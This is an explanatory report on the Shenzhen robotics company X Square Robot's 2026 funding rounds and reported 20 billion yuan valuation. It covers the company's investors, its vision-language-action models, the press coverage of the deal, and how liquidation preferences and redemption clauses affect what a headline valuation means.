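# X Square Robot's 2026 Series C funding at a $2.94 billion valuation

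## What X Square Robot announced

X Square Robot, a company in Shenzhen, China, develops AI models for controlling robots and builds some of the robots that run them. In a press release of 29 June 2026, X Square Robot (2026) announced that it had closed four consecutive funding rounds, ending in a Series C, and that its valuation exceeded 20 billion yuan, or $2.8 billion. Other coverage converted the 20 billion yuan to $2.94 billion.

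The company works on embodied AI, which perceives and acts in the physical world through a robot. The press also calls this physical AI. *China's robot makers have mastered the moves*, a Reuters report in Arab News, describes the aim as software that lets robots understand their surroundings, learn unfamiliar tasks and adapt without being programmed for every job.

A startup pays for such work by selling new shares to investors in separate deals called rounds. Small early investments come first, followed by Series A, B and C. The letter does not determine the size of the deal, and a company can add rounds between letters and mark them with plus signs, as X Square did with the A++ round it announced in January 2026. Usually one lead investor negotiates the terms and invests the most, and others join on the same terms. The post-money valuation is the price per share in the round multiplied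 by the total number of shares, including the new ones. It is not the amount investors paid. A valuation of 20 billion yuan could result from investors paying 1 billion yuan for 5% of the company or 5 billion yuan for 25%.

In June, X Square disclosed its valuation and named some of its investors. The investment firm IDG took part in the Series C, while HongShan (formerly Sequoia China) and the phone maker Xiaomi had each backed several rounds. The company said that Meituan, Alibaba, ByteDance and Xiaomi had each led at least one of its rounds, and claimed to be the only embodied AI company in China for which all four had done so. It devoted one sentence to the use of the money, citing core technologies and foundational research. Most of the rest of the announcement describes its models, its data collection and two household projects. One is a cleaning service in Shenzhen and Beijing in which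 robots work beside human cleaners, and the other is a programme that places robots with families for up to a month.

The release does not state how much money each round raised, who led the Series C, or what the company earns. In January, X Square Robot (2026) did report raising 1 billion yuan, or about $140 million, in its A++ round. On the day of the June announcement, another Shenzhen robot maker, AI² Robotics, disclosed that it had raised nearly 5 billion yuan at a valuation also above 20 billion yuan, according to Gasgoo's *Seeds* (2026), an article on a car-industry news site. Companies keep such sums private for many ordinary reasons, so the omission does not show that X Square's rounds were small. But without the amounts, outsiders cannot work out how much of the company the new investors bought or how long the money will last.

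Later reports fill only some of the gaps. Gasgoo identified the 20 billion yuan as a post-money figure, which the English release does not, and counted more than 30 backers, including China Mobile and the National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund. It listed the newly closed rounds as B+, B++ and C, and mentioned a late-April Series B led by Xiaomi's investment arm and Sequoia China. Gasgoo's *X Square Robot Reportedly Files Confidentially for a Hong Kong IPO* (2026) also counts four rounds, from Series B to Series C, within two months. None of these reports names a lead investor for the Series C. Dotson (2026), in *Chinese robotics outfits AI2 Robotics and X Square Robots each secure funding*, cited a Bloomberg report that X Square had not disclosed the amount raised.

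Revenue is equally unclear. In April, *X Square Robot's Wang Qian* (Pandaily, 2026) reported that early commercial revenue was coming from education, hospitality and elder care, but neither Gasgoo in August nor Reuters in the autumn gave a figure. Gasgoo also relayed reports that X Square had confidentially applied to list its shares in Hong Kong, on which the company had not commented. A listing could eventually reveal the company's revenue because a prospectus must contain accounts, but a confidential application keeps the draft out of public view in the early stages.

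### The press trail

In *X Square Robot attracts big names as its full-stack embodied AI strategy*, Yu gave the valuation as above 20 billion yuan ($2.94 billion). Bamboo Works, a Hong Kong publisher of business content, released the article on 30 June. The American financial site Benzinga reposted it on 1 July as outside content that its staff had not edited. The announcement on the company's website is also dated 1 July, so the funding is often reported as July news.

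Little of this coverage amounts to independent checking. Bamboo Works says it publishes some sponsored content but does not say whether Yu's article is sponsored. When it launched, Bamboo Works (2021) described itself as a premium content provider for small and mid-sized listed companies. The stronger reason for doubt is that a paragraph about factories, logistics and elder care appears word for word in both Yu's article and the announcement on the company's own site (X Square Robot, 2026), but not in the newswire version. The company may have supplied the text, or it may have copied it from the article a day later. Either way, the article cannot serve as a second source for what the company says about itself.

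The trade press also stayed close to the release. The Robot Report's *X Square Robot brings its valuation to $2.8B* (2026) follows it almost point by point, but attributes many of the claims to the company. Dotson wrote that both Shenzhen firms had passed 50 billion yuan, "or about $2.8 billion", which must be an error, because 50 billion yuan is about $7 billion. Even Reuters, which interviewed robotics executives itself, took its figure of roughly $3 billion from company disclosures. The valuation therefore rests on X Square's word, as is normal for a private company whose shares have no public price, and its repetition across half a dozen outlets is not independent confirmation.

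On the same day, X Square and AI² Robotics each claimed to be the first embodied AI company in the Greater Bay Area (Hong Kong, Macau and the neighbouring cities of Guangdong province) to pass a valuation of 20 billion yuan. Gasgoo's *Who Was First?* (2026) pointed out that only one of them could be right, but it described both deals only as recent and gave no closing dates, so it remains unclear which company was first. In its English release, X Square claimed only to be among China's highest-valued embodied AI startups.

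### The company and its founders

Chief executive Wang Qian founded X Square in December 2023. According to KrASIA's *A PR stunt*, an interview from about mid-2025, he earned bachelor's and master's degrees at Tsinghua University and a doctorate at the University of Southern California, then ran a quantitative hedge fund in the United States. He said he lost sleep over having left robotics. In 2023 he closed the fund and returned to China. iTiger's *This Company Secured 8 Funding Rounds in Two Years* reports that X Square launched officially after Lenovo Star, an early-stage investor, provided its first funding.

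Pandaily's account is similar, but it says Wang turned to finance midway through the doctorate and does not say that he finished it. It also calls him a pioneer of the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. That label is broader than its basis, which is early work on attention, the transformer's central mechanism. Wang published that work in 2014, three years before the transformer appeared.

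Wang Hao, the technology chief, holds a doctorate in computational physics from Peking University and led the algorithm team for the Fengshenbang language models at the research institute IDEA. Pandaily presents the pairing as reflecting the company's central idea that a general-purpose robot brain requires expertise in both large models and robot learning. Reuters quotes another co-founder, chief operating officer Yang Qian, whose name resembles the chief executive's.

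X Square Robot also appears under several other names in English. Its Chinese name is 自变量机器人, and the first three characters (*zì biànliàng*) are the mathematical term for an independent variable, usually written as x. Machine translations therefore call the company "Independent Variable" or "Autonomous Variable", and Internet Info Agency's *Zibian Robot Secretly Files for Hong Kong IPO* (2026) uses "Zibian Robot". The company's robots, sold in English as the Quanta series, appear in Gasgoo's articles as "Quantum". The names of its models all begin with WALL, after the Great Wall.

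### From written rules to learned movement

X Square mainly offers its investors a way of controlling robots, which can be explained with a task as simple as putting a cup on a plate.

To program a robot with rules to put a cup on a plate, an engineer breaks the job into steps and writes each one down. The program finds the cup by comparing the camera image with a stored shape. It looks up where and how hard to grip the cup, calculates a path to the plate, lowers the arm by a set distance and opens the gripper. This works very well on a production line, where the same cup arrives at the same spot thousands of times a day. In a kitchen, the cup may lie on its side or have a spoon in it, and the plate may be half under a newspaper. The engineer has to foresee each of these cases and write a rule for it.

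A vision-language-action model, or VLA, replaces the written steps with a large neural network that takes camera images and an instruction ("put the cup on the plate") and outputs movements of the arm and gripper. The robot makes a short movement, the cameras supply new images, and the model computes the next movement, until the cup is on the plate. The network has learned from many recorded examples of robots doing similar tasks, often with a person steering them, so nobody has to program how to hold this particular cup. If the cup tips over, the next image shows this, and a model with good enough training adjusts.

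X Square chose the end-to-end version of this approach from the start, in which a single model turns images into movements. The alternative is a chain of separate modules for perception, planning and control. According to Pandaily, Wang Qian argues that every handover between modules introduces errors and delay. iTiger reports that critics at the time favoured modular or specialised models and doubted that a startup could bear the risk of one large unified model.

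One advantage of rules is that an engineer can read the program and work out what it will do with a cup it was written to handle, whereas only testing shows how often a VLA will succeed. Wang told KrASIA that a camera with rule-based control was fine for basic picking and placing, and that older technology often works better in factories because of the speed and accuracy customers demand. He expected VLAs to be more useful in places too varied for anyone to write the rules.

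A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and produces text. Given a photograph of the table, it can output "the cup is to the left of the plate", but it cannot move anything. VLMs and VLAs can both be foundation models, which are large models that developers train on broad data and then use for many tasks, with or without adaptation. Pretraining is the initial training on broad data. Fine-tuning is further training on examples of a particular task, such as a few hundred recordings of cups and plates. A test is zero-shot if developers have not fine-tuned the model on the task, although pretraining may have included similar tasks.

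If a robot needs new recordings and fine-tuning for each new kitchen, its maker has to spend engineering time on every customer. A robot that could handle new kitchens after pretraining alone would be far cheaper to deploy, and a valuation in the billions makes more sense for a company that can build one.

A world action model (WAM) learns to predict future video of a scene as well as the robot's movements. Along with the command to close the gripper, it produces a forecast of the cup rising or slipping. Predicting a slip is meant to help the model choose a better grip. X Square had published models of both types before the announcement. It introduced WALL-B in April 2026 and says it trains the model's perception, language, action and physical prediction within one network.

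## The funding rounds and who invested

X Square has paid for its models by selling shares. Gasgoo, using the company database Qichacha, counted 14 rounds from the founding in December 2023 to the Series C, or about one every two months. Eleven of them have a known date or investor. CNMRA, a robotics trade site, lists three of the early ones. iTiger names the first investor as "Lenovo Star", which is better known in English as Legend Star.

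| Round | Date announced | Sum (yuan) | Lead | Reported valuation (yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First money | December 2023 | Unknown | Legend Star (only known investor) | Unknown |
| Angel | 27 March 2024 | Tens of millions | Unity Ventures (only known investor) | Unknown |
| Pre-A | 12 March 2025 | Hundreds of millions | Unclear; Meridian Capital, Yunqi Partners and GF Xinde invested | Unknown |
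| A | 12 May 2025 | Hundreds of millions | Meituan | Unknown |
| A+ | 8 September 2025 | Nearly 1 billion | Alibaba Cloud and Guoke Investment | Unknown |
| A++ | 12 January 2026 | 1 billion ($140 million) | Accounts differ; ByteDance and HongShan invested | Unknown |
| No letter | 25 February 2026 | Several hundred million | SAIC Capital and a CICC-SAIC fund | "Highest this year", according to the company |
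| B | 21 April 2026 (closed late March to early April) | Nearly 2 billion ($293 million) | Xiaomi and HongShan | Above 10 billion |
| B+ | 29 June 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| B++ | 29 June 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| C | 29 June 2026 | Unknown | Unknown; IDG took part | Above 20 billion |

The three missing rounds probably took place before November 2025. iTiger counted eight rounds by then, but only five of the rounds in the table are that old. Later counts are consistent with this. Gasgoo's *X Square Robot Secures Hundreds of Millions of Yuan in Fresh Funding* (2026) gives 10 rounds by February, and the B, B+, B++ and C rounds bring the total to 14. CNMRA also lists Delian Capital, Lightspeed China Partners and Legend Capital as shareholders in May 2025 but doesn't say when they bought their shares, so they may have invested in some of the missing rounds.

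The February round had no letter, so it is easy to overlook, and several later chronologies go straight from A++ to B. Caixin's *Robotics Startup X Square Secures Fresh Funding Amid Valuation Surge* (2026) reports that X Square claimed the highest valuation so far that year of any embodied AI company that had disclosed a financing. Three rivals had just passed 10 billion yuan, so if the claim was right, X Square was above 10 billion before its Series B. That agrees with *连融 4 轮，投资方群星闪耀，自变量估值突破 200 亿* (2026), in which the technology site iFanr (爱范儿) put the company well past 10 billion by late April. The often-repeated doubling in two months may therefore have taken longer.

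The news portal Phoenix (凤凰网) put the company's total funding at more than 5 billion yuan in *还没大规模赚钱，估值先上200亿，自变量为何急着秘密上市？* (2026). But CNMRA reported that the company had already raised more than 1 billion yuan by May 2025, and adding A+, A++, the February round and Series B brings the total to 5 billion or slightly more. Either the last three rounds were small, or "more than 5 billion" is a loose minimum that barely accounts for them. The second seems likelier, given how many new investors joined in those rounds.

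### The four consecutive rounds

The business site TMTPost (钛媒体) reports in *自变量已秘密递表，第三代机器人将在Q4面市* that the four rounds X Square Robot announced in June were B, B+, B++ and C, and that the company completed them all between late April and the end of June.

Wang Qian announced the Series B on 21 April at a Beijing event described in China Daily's *X Square Robot raises series B financing* (2026). But the Hong Kong news agency etnet (經濟通) reported in *字節跳動、上汽等入股具身智能機器人研發商自變量科技* (2026) that the round had closed between late March and early April. Counted from that closing rather than the announcement, the four rounds took about three months. Wang also presented WALL-B at the event, so the Series B investors had committed their money before the public saw the model, although the company may well have shown it to them privately.

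Three months is still quick, but other robot makers were raising money at a similar pace. ROBOTERA (2026), a robotics company in Beijing, raised 1 billion yuan in March and announced a further round of more than $200 million in May.

In May, 經濟通 found in registry data that a ByteDance affiliate and a fund of the carmaker SAIC had recently become shareholders of X Square's main operating company. The entries confirm that both investors hold shares, but they appeared months after X Square announced the investments, so they don't reliably show when the investments were made.

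A listed company that had invested in X Square published the terms in a stock-market filing on 1 June, according to *资本“用脚投票”，凭什么给自变量投出200亿估值？* (2026), an admiring article in 每日经济新闻 (National Business Daily). The parties had commissioned an outside appraisal and agreed on a pre-money valuation (the value before the new money came in) of 20 billion yuan. The newspaper takes this as evidence that the market had settled on 20 billion before the 30-odd institutions invested. But B+, B++ and C closed in the weeks around 1 June, so the listed company was probably one of those institutions. The filing does show that the valuation had reached 20 billion yuan by the start of June, and it is a source for that figure other than X Square itself.

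### How a plus round works

Suppose a startup has closed its Series A. It agreed with the lead investor on a price and the rights attached to the new shares, such as getting money back before the founders if the company is sold. Four months later, another investor wants to join. The startup has made progress, but not enough to justify renegotiating everything.

The company and the new investor agree on a price, often the Series A price or somewhat more, and reuse most of the Series A contract. Existing shareholders approve the new shares, and some buy a few to keep their percentage from shrinking. Once the money arrives, the company issues the shares and calls the deal A+. A second such deal is called A++. When the company has a new product to show or wants a much larger sum, it usually negotiates new terms and moves on to the next letter. These labels are only customs, so X Square could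 leave its February round without one.

A founder who expects the price to rise can sell fewer shares by raising money in stages. For example, a company worth 10 billion yuan might need 3 billion (the numbers are invented). If it raises everything at once, the new investors own 3 of 13 billion, or 23%. If it raises 1 billion now, another billion when investors value it at 14 billion, and a third when they value it at 19 billion, the new investors own about 19%. If the price falls instead, the founder would have done better to raise all 3 billion at the start.

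Wang told iTiger that fundraising took up most of the time he had left after strategy and technology, and that it had been the company's biggest early difficulty. According to iTiger, X Square raises money the same way it develops products, in small steps repeated quickly.

Investors also have reasons to want several closings. A venture firm may decide in weeks, while a state fund or a listed company may need approvals and an appraisal like the one behind the 1 June filing. Separate closings let each invest when it is ready, and nobody has to supply a huge sum alone. An investor who waited until June could also judge WALL-B, which had been public since April, but paid a higher price than earlier investors.

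Earlier shareholders benefit too, because every higher price raises the value of the shares they already own. 凤凰网 reports that HongShan has invested in every round since it came in at A+, and 爱范儿 reports that Xiaomi's investment arm has invested three times in a row. Some of the investors agreeing to the higher prices therefore stood to gain from them, which is a reason not to treat each round as an independent opinion from the market. But they were also putting in new money at those prices, which they would be unlikely to do if they thought the company was worth much less.

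Ji Wei, whose firm was an early investor, told iTiger that each round raises the expectations the company has to meet. By August, bankers were telling 钛媒体 that a valuation of 20 billion yuan might make raising more private money harder and more expensive, and that a stock-market listing was the natural way out.

### Who the backers are

爱范儿 sorts the investors into internet companies, state-backed funds, industrial firms and venture capital. 凤凰网 applies the often-quoted figure of more than 30 institutions to the company's whole history, while 每日经济新闻 applies it to the Series B+, B++ and C rounds.

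Explanations of why the internet companies invested come mostly from commentators. 爱范儿 argues that such firms look first at technical quality when they invest in hardware, so investment by four rivals is a judgement on X Square's technology. Alibaba Cloud had not invested in embodied AI before the A+ round, according to iTiger, which suggests it chose with some care. Wang told iTiger that X Square had far less funding than its American peers and needed patient capital and strategic investors, meaning companies with a business interest in robots as well as a financial one.

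Many state-backed investors joined the latest rounds. 爱范儿 lists the National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund, the state investor SDIC Innovation, Shenzhen's state investment company and the guidance fund of Bao'an, a district of Shenzhen. China Mobile, the state-owned phone operator, invested twice in a row. 每日经济新闻 cites China's new five-year plan, which includes embodied AI among its future industries, as a reason for the state investment, and says these funds bring local industrial contacts and help with supply chains. Public money also went into earlier rounds, although 爱范儿 calls the arrival of state-backed investors a new trend. Guoke Investment, which 每日经济新闻 counts as a state investor, co-led the A+ round, and funds from Beijing, Shenzhen and Wuxi took part in A++.

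Industrial firms have the most concrete motives. Among the investors, 爱范儿 lists the phone maker Honor, the carmaker Chery, a Shenyang car-industry investor, the electronics company Hongxin and 58 Group, whose platform sells household services. It writes that 58 wants robots for housework and the carmakers want robots for their production lines. 每日经济新闻 also lists a fund in which Renault takes part. When SAIC led the February round, X Square told Caixin that money from the car industry would speed up the use of its technology in vehicle manufacturing.

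The venture firms invested for a financial return, and some of the early ones said openly that it looked uncertain. Wang Xiao, one of the first investors, told iTiger that he had backed the team for its potential but was not fully convinced by the idea of one large model. Chen Yu of Yunqi was persuaded by how consistently Wang Qian had pursued that idea. Chen also expected a shakeout in 2026, because valuations were outpacing what the companies could sell. Later backers include HongShan, IDG, Source Code Capital and Fortune Capital.

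每日经济新闻 interprets this line-up as a sign that investors are concentrating their money on a few leaders, including X Square. But many of the same investors have also backed its competitors. According to Yicai's *China's Embodied AI Financing Jumps Five Times to Nearly USD14 Billion* (2026), HongShan took part in 20 rounds at 14 embodied AI companies in the first half of 2026, and Meituan and its affiliates backed seven. HongShan and IDG also both joined ROBOTERA's May round. With stakes in 14 companies, HongShan is betting on the field and probably does not know which of them will win.

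### The claim about four technology companies

The evidence mostly supports X Square's claim to be the only company of its kind with all four as lead investors. Meituan led the Series A, and its sister fund Dragon Ball also invested. Alibaba Cloud and Guoke co-led the A+ round. China Daily names only Xiaomi as the lead investor in the Series B, but Cheng reports in *Xiaomi, HongShan back X Square Robot in Series B round* that Xiaomi and HongShan co-led it.

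It is unclear whether ByteDance led the A++ round. In January, the company's English release named no lead. X Square Robot's Chinese-language *自變量獲字節、紅杉等10億元投資，構建物理世界的基礎模型* (2026) listed six investors, with ByteDance first, and described them as investing jointly. Press reports went a little further. Xu (2026), in *X Square Robot Raises USD143 Million in A++ Round Backed by ByteDance*, wrote that a group including ByteDance, HongShan and a Beijing fund had led the round, and Gasgoo's *X Square Robot raises RMB 1 billion from ByteDance, Sequoia and others* lists the same three as co-leads. By June, 爱范儿 was calling ByteDance the lead, and X Square included it among its lead investors. ByteDance most likely shared the lead with others, so it is fair to say it led the round if a shared lead counts.

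The word "only" has some outside support. Yicai wrote in July that no other embodied AI company in China had investment of any kind from all four. If so, no other company can have had all four as lead investors. But Yicai does not explain how it checked, and 經濟通 had said the same in May, so both may have taken it from X Square.

The headline of the June release goes too far in calling the four investors "all four major Chinese internet technology leaders". It leaves out Tencent, which Yicai lists among the internet giants investing in the sector. In January X Square made the same claim about three investors. Each added name makes the combination rarer, and a rival backed by Tencent, JD.com and two others could make a similar claim.

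### When an investor is also a customer

每日经济新闻 considers backers such as 58 Group and the carmakers especially valuable because they provide places to use the robots as well as money. A young robot company needs access to working factories and homes to find out where its machines fail. Their investment also means that people who know the work have looked at the technology and thought it worth trying.

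A purchase or trial by a shareholder is weaker evidence that anyone wants to buy the robots at full price. A customer with no shares gains only if the robot is useful, while a shareholder also gains if the company looks successful, especially shortly before a listing, and can write off a disappointing trial as part of the cost of the investment. In an extreme case, an investor might put 100 million yuan into a startup and then order robots for 20 million, which the startup could report as sales even though the money came from its own investor. Nothing in the coverage suggests that X Square has done this, but its revenue figures would be more informative if it reported sales to shareholders separately.

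The known cases are mixed. 58 Group gave X Square a way into people's homes through a cleaning service, but 凤凰网 found that the service had faded from the company's publicity by the second half of 2026. 凤凰网 mentions no orders from SAIC, Chery or Renault, and the one car-industry trial it mentions is at a supplier of seats and interiors to BMW Brilliance, BMW's Chinese joint venture. That looks like more independent interest, though BMW Brilliance builds its cars in Shenyang, where one of X Square's car-industry investors is based. Gasgoo's *X Square Closes Multiple Major Funding Rounds, Valuation Exceeds 20 Billion* (2026) describes a joint venture with the home-furnishing company Holike, which opens a sales channel to people renovating their homes, though it is unclear whether they will buy robots.

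The delivery company SF let X Square test its robots sorting real parcels at an SF warehouse in Shenzhen in August, but SF does not appear in the published lists of X Square's investors. In May, it had led a funding round for ROBOTERA, a competitor.

凤凰网 judged that both the car-parts and parcel trials fell well short of large-scale deliveries. Repeat orders from customers that own no shares in X Square, at prices that cover its costs, would be much better evidence of demand. Wang seems to have set a similar standard for the whole industry. According to an AI-generated digest that Caixin attached to its February article, he said that no robot had yet earned a customer more than it cost.

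## What a valuation of 20 billion yuan measures

The two dollar figures in the coverage, Yu's $2.94 billion and X Square Robot's "over $2.8 billion", are both conversions of 20 billion yuan. Yu's implies a rate of about 6.80 yuan to the dollar, and the company's about 7.14. The market rate was much closer to Yu's. Trading Economics' *Offshore Yuan Rebounds* (2026) put the yuan at about 6.79 on 19 June. On 29 June, the day of the announcement, the official midpoint was 6.8175, according to China Daily's *Briefly 2026-06-30* (2026), and the yuan could trade up to 2% above or below it. At the midpoint, 20 billion yuan is $2.93 billion.

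A rate of 7.14 was already out of date in January, when the monthly average was 6.97, according to FRED's *Chinese Yuan Renminbi to U.S. Dollar Spot Exchange Rate* (2026), a Federal Reserve series. X Square Robot may have taken the conversion in its January announcement, 1 billion yuan to about $140 million, and multiplied it by 20 to get $2.8 billion. The figure in the June release is low but still correct, because the release gives it as "over" that amount.

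Translation has caused a much bigger error. Chinese uses units of 亿 (100 million) for large sums, so 20 billion is written as 200亿. One machine-translated report gave the valuation as 200 billion yuan. Deep News' *Self-Variable Robotics Secures New Multi-Billion Yuan Funding Round* has the same mistake for an earlier round, giving January's 1 billion yuan (10亿) as "ten-billion-yuan".

### Price times shares

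The post-money valuation, or share price times number of shares, normally also counts shares that the company has set aside for employees' stock options. Two more formulas connect it to the money raised:

- Pre-money valuation = post-money valuation − new money
- Share of the company sold = new money ÷ post-money valuation

In its Series B, X Square raised nearly 2 billion yuan at a valuation above 10 billion. If that was a post-money valuation, the pre-money valuation was more than 8 billion and the investors bought less than 20% of the company.

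It was probably smaller still, since the valuation seems to have passed 10 billion yuan by the February round. An AI-generated digest from Caixin (2026) supports this. Unless the share price then fell, the Series B brought the valuation to about 12 billion or more. The investors would then have bought at most about 17% of the company, and the later rise to 20 billion would be closer to 67% than to 100%.

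Part of any such rise is simply the cash that investors pay in. Suppose, hypothetically, that a company has 1 billion shares worth 10 yuan each, so its valuation is 10 billion. It then raises 3 billion at a post-money valuation of 20 billion. The pre-money valuation is 17 billion, so each old share is now worth 17 yuan, and the new investors receive about 176 million shares at that price. Of the 10 billion rise, 3 billion is new cash and 7 billion is a higher price for the existing company. The split depends on how much the company raises:

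| New money (billion yuan) | Pre-money valuation (billion yuan) | Rise in share price | Share sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | 90% | 5% |
| 3 | 17 | 70% | 15% |
| 5 | 15 | 50% | 25% |

Without the sizes of X Square's last three rounds, we can't tell which of these rows is closest. The company told Caixin that 20 billion yuan was the post-money valuation (*Chinese Startup X Square Robot Hits 20 Billion Yuan Valuation*, 2026), but the listed investor's filing of 1 June gave 20 billion as the pre-money valuation. These can both be right, because the company said "more than" 20 billion. If the investors in that round put in 1 billion, for example, the post-money valuation was 21 billion.

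In the middle row, investors who bought 15% of the company set the price for all of it, and smaller purchases do the same. In nearly a quarter of the roughly 250 venture and private-equity deals that the Chinese law firm Han Kun advised on in 2025, investors bought less than 5% of the company (Han Kun, 2026). Those investors judged the price good enough for a small stake, without having to decide whether they would buy the whole company at that price.

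### What the new investors buy

Venture investors also tend to hold preferred shares, which carry rights that the ordinary shares held by founders and employees lack. Chinese law has no formal class of preferred shares, so investors write similar rights into their contracts, as the law firm Zhong Lun explains in Chambers' *Venture Capital 2026* (2026).

The liquidation preference matters most for the valuation. It entitles investors to an agreed sum, often their money back with interest, before other shareholders receive anything from a sale or winding-up of the company. Investors with a non-participating preference can take the larger of that sum and an ordinary percentage share of the proceeds. If the preference is participating, they take the agreed sum first and then a percentage of what remains.

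Suppose the investors who paid 3 billion yuan for 15% of the hypothetical company have a liquidation preference equal to what they paid, without interest, and nobody else has one. The company then sells for 10 billion yuan, half its last valuation.

| Terms | New investors receive (billion yuan) | Everyone else receives (billion yuan) |
|---|---|---|
| No preference | 1.5 | 8.5 |
| Non-participating preference | 3 | 7 |
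| Participating preference | 4.05 | 5.95 |

If the company loses half its value and there is no liquidation preference, every shareholder loses half. With a non-participating preference, the new investors get all their money back, and the other shareholders receive 7 billion yuan for a stake worth 17 billion on paper. With a participating preference, the new investors make a 35% profit.

A new share with these rights is therefore worth more than an old share without them. The post-money formula applies the price of a new share to every share, including the founders', so the headline valuation can exceed what the whole company would sell for, even if the new investors paid a reasonable price for their own shares.

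X Square's terms are not public, so outsiders can't tell whether its Series C investors have a liquidation preference or which kind. Such preferences are common in China, though. Han Kun found them in 89% of its 2025 deals, and 81% of those preferences were participating. In onshore deals, where investors own shares directly in the Chinese company, 89% of the preferences were participating. X Square's funding appears to be at least partly onshore, since registry data list a ByteDance affiliate and a SAIC fund as shareholders of its main operating company.

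Earlier investors often have preferences too. If every X Square investor had one, investors would receive at least the first 5 billion yuan from a sale, based on the total funding Phoenix reported. The founders and employees would take most of the loss in a sale at a low price.

Another common right, the anti-dilution clause, gives investors extra shares or other compensation if the company later sells shares at a lower price than they paid. Han Kun found these clauses in 86% of its deals. If X Square ever had to raise money at a valuation of 15 billion yuan, such a clause could shift part of the loss from the Series C investors to the founders.

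### How far a headline can exceed fair value

Gornall and Strebulaev (2020), in *Squaring venture capital valuations with reality*, estimated this gap for 135 American unicorns (private companies with reported valuations above $1 billion). They worked out the rights of each class of shares from the companies' legal filings. Then they treated each class as an option-like claim on the company's eventual value and calculated what they call the fair value, which is the company value at which the newest shares would be worth what investors had just paid.

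Gornall and Strebulaev found that the reported valuations of 135 companies were on average 48% above fair value, with 14 of them more than 100% above it. Ordinary shares were overvalued by 56%, and 65 of the companies fell below $1 billion at fair value. At 15% of the companies, the newest investors were guaranteed a return in a stock-market listing. At 24% they could veto a listing at a low price, and at 30% they had priority over all other investors.

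The payments company Square shows how large the effect can be. In October 2014 it sold new shares at $15.46 each. Multiplying that price by its 388 million shares and options gave a headline valuation of $6 billion. But the new investors were entitled to at least $15.46 a share if the company was sold and $18.56 if it listed, ahead of every other shareholder. In a 2017 draft, Gornall and Strebulaev estimated Square's fair value at $2.2 billion. Square listed at $9 a share a year after the 2014 share sale, and those investors received extra shares to make up the difference. At $9, the original 388 million shares would have been worth about $3.5 billion, well below the headline valuation but well above the fair-value estimate.

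A company's headline valuation can rise while the company loses value. The 2017 draft gives the example of SpaceX, which raised money in August 2008, during the financial crisis and after several failed launches. Its headline valuation rose 36%, but it had promised the new investors twice their money back. By the model's estimate, its fair value had fallen 67%.

This can badly mislead employees about the value of their options. Square granted options at $9.11 around the time of the 2014 round. Subtracting that from the new investors' price suggests each option was worth about $6.34, while the model gives $2.85.

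Applying the American average to X Square would reduce 20 billion yuan to about 13.5 billion. That figure is not an estimate of X Square's value, because the right adjustment depends on the terms of the deal, which are unknown. Overvaluation in the 2017 draft ranged from 5% to 250%, which would put X Square anywhere from about 19 billion yuan to less than 6 billion.

The gap may be larger in China, because participating preferences are common there and many investors can also demand their money back if the company does not list. But preferred shares usually become ordinary shares in a successful listing, so the gap should be smaller for a company close to listing. Gasgoo reported that X Square has applied confidentially to list in Hong Kong, so its gap may be smaller if the listing goes ahead.

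The method also assumes that the newest investors paid the right price for their shares. If investors are too optimistic about robots in general, the headline valuation is too high for another reason, one that analyzing share rights can't detect.

### Clauses that let investors sell back their shares

A redemption clause lets investors require the company, its founders or both to buy back the investors' shares if, for example, the company misses a deadline for listing. Han Kun found such clauses in 80% of its 2025 deals and 87% of the onshore ones. About five in six of the clauses covered a missed listing deadline, so roughly two thirds of all the deals had that protection. Most deadlines were at least three years away, and many were more than five.

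In Chambers, Zhong Lun gives a higher figure of more than 90% of Chinese venture deals, but does not describe its sample. Han Kun's 80% was the lowest in nine years, and the firm suggests several reasons, including founders' growing resistance after well-known disputes and more investment in companies that operate mainly in the United States, where redemption rights are less common.

The buyback price is normally the original investment plus interest, which averaged about 8% a year in Han Kun's deals. If the hypothetical investors above had a buyback clause with a four-year deadline and the company failed to list by then, they would be entitled to almost 4 billion yuan for their 3 billion. The company would probably have spent much of the original money by that point.

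For this reason, investors often want the founders to be liable as well. The company was the only party liable in just a tenth or so of Han Kun's onshore deals with a redemption clause. Founders often negotiate a cap on their liability, such as the value of their own shares. Without a cap, they can face seizure of assets, travel restrictions and credit blacklists, according to Zhong Lun.

Investors who have the right to sell their shares may still not get paid. According to ECGI, a corporate-governance research network, Chinese courts generally uphold clauses that bind founders personally but are more cautious when the company itself has to pay. To buy back shares, the company must reduce its capital, and founders have little reason to cooperate when the business is struggling.

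Caixin's *Why China's Venture Capital Buyback Safety Net Is Fraying* (2026) reports that investors are invoking buyback clauses far more often as going public has become harder. Its AI-generated digest cites a law firm's 2024 analysis in which investors won more than 80% of buyback cases, but few recovered everything they were owed. According to another AI-generated Caixin digest (2024), industry insiders estimated that fewer than one in five companies could meet their commitments after losing in court.

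How long investors can wait is also unsettled, according to Zhong Lun. In December 2025, a judge of China's Supreme People's Court said that investors should generally act within six months if the contract sets no deadline. A Beijing court had declined to apply that limit earlier that year.

A redemption clause is therefore worth something to an investor, but much less than a bank deposit paying 8%. It still helps explain how investors can accept a high headline price, because part of what they are buying resembles a risky loan. No public information shows whether X Square has agreed to such a clause. A redemption deadline would give the company a reason to list quickly, but so would a need for more cash, so outsiders can infer little about the contracts from its reported listing application.

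### Pricing a company with little disclosed revenue

Investors can value an established company from its profits, or from what others pay for similar companies with similar sales. Neither method works well for X Square, because it has disclosed no revenue figure and its investors care mainly about what its models may be able to do in several years. Investors have to estimate how valuable the company could become and how likely that is.

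Investors can value a company in the billions without thinking it is likely to succeed. As an invented example, suppose they give X Square a 10% chance of success within seven years and expect to lose everything otherwise. If they want an average return of 15% a year, the company would have to be worth about 530 billion yuan, or $78 billion, if it succeeded to justify a valuation of 20 billion yuan now. It would have to be worth even more if it issued new shares along the way.

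Investors have priced other robot companies in a similar way. Reuters' *Former Cruise CEO Vogt's robotics startup valued at $2 billion* reported that The Bot Company, an American startup less than a year old, had raised $150 million at a $2 billion valuation before releasing a product. This makes X Square's price look less unusual, but it is weak evidence that the price is right, since investors could be making the same mistake about both companies.

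The sale of LaNova Medicines, a Chinese drug developer, is better evidence that a company without products on the market can be worth a lot, because the price was for the whole business rather than a small stake with special protections. A listed drug company bought LaNova in 2025 for about $951 million, according to Chambers. Nearly half of that was for cash LaNova already held, leaving about $500 million for the rest of the company.

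However, AstraZeneca and Merck had licensed drugs from LaNova, so large companies with their own experts had made commercial commitments to its work. X Square has yet to show similar commitments publicly. Its investors may have seen some, or revenue figures, in private. If so, the price they were willing to pay reflects evidence about the business that outsiders can't confirm.

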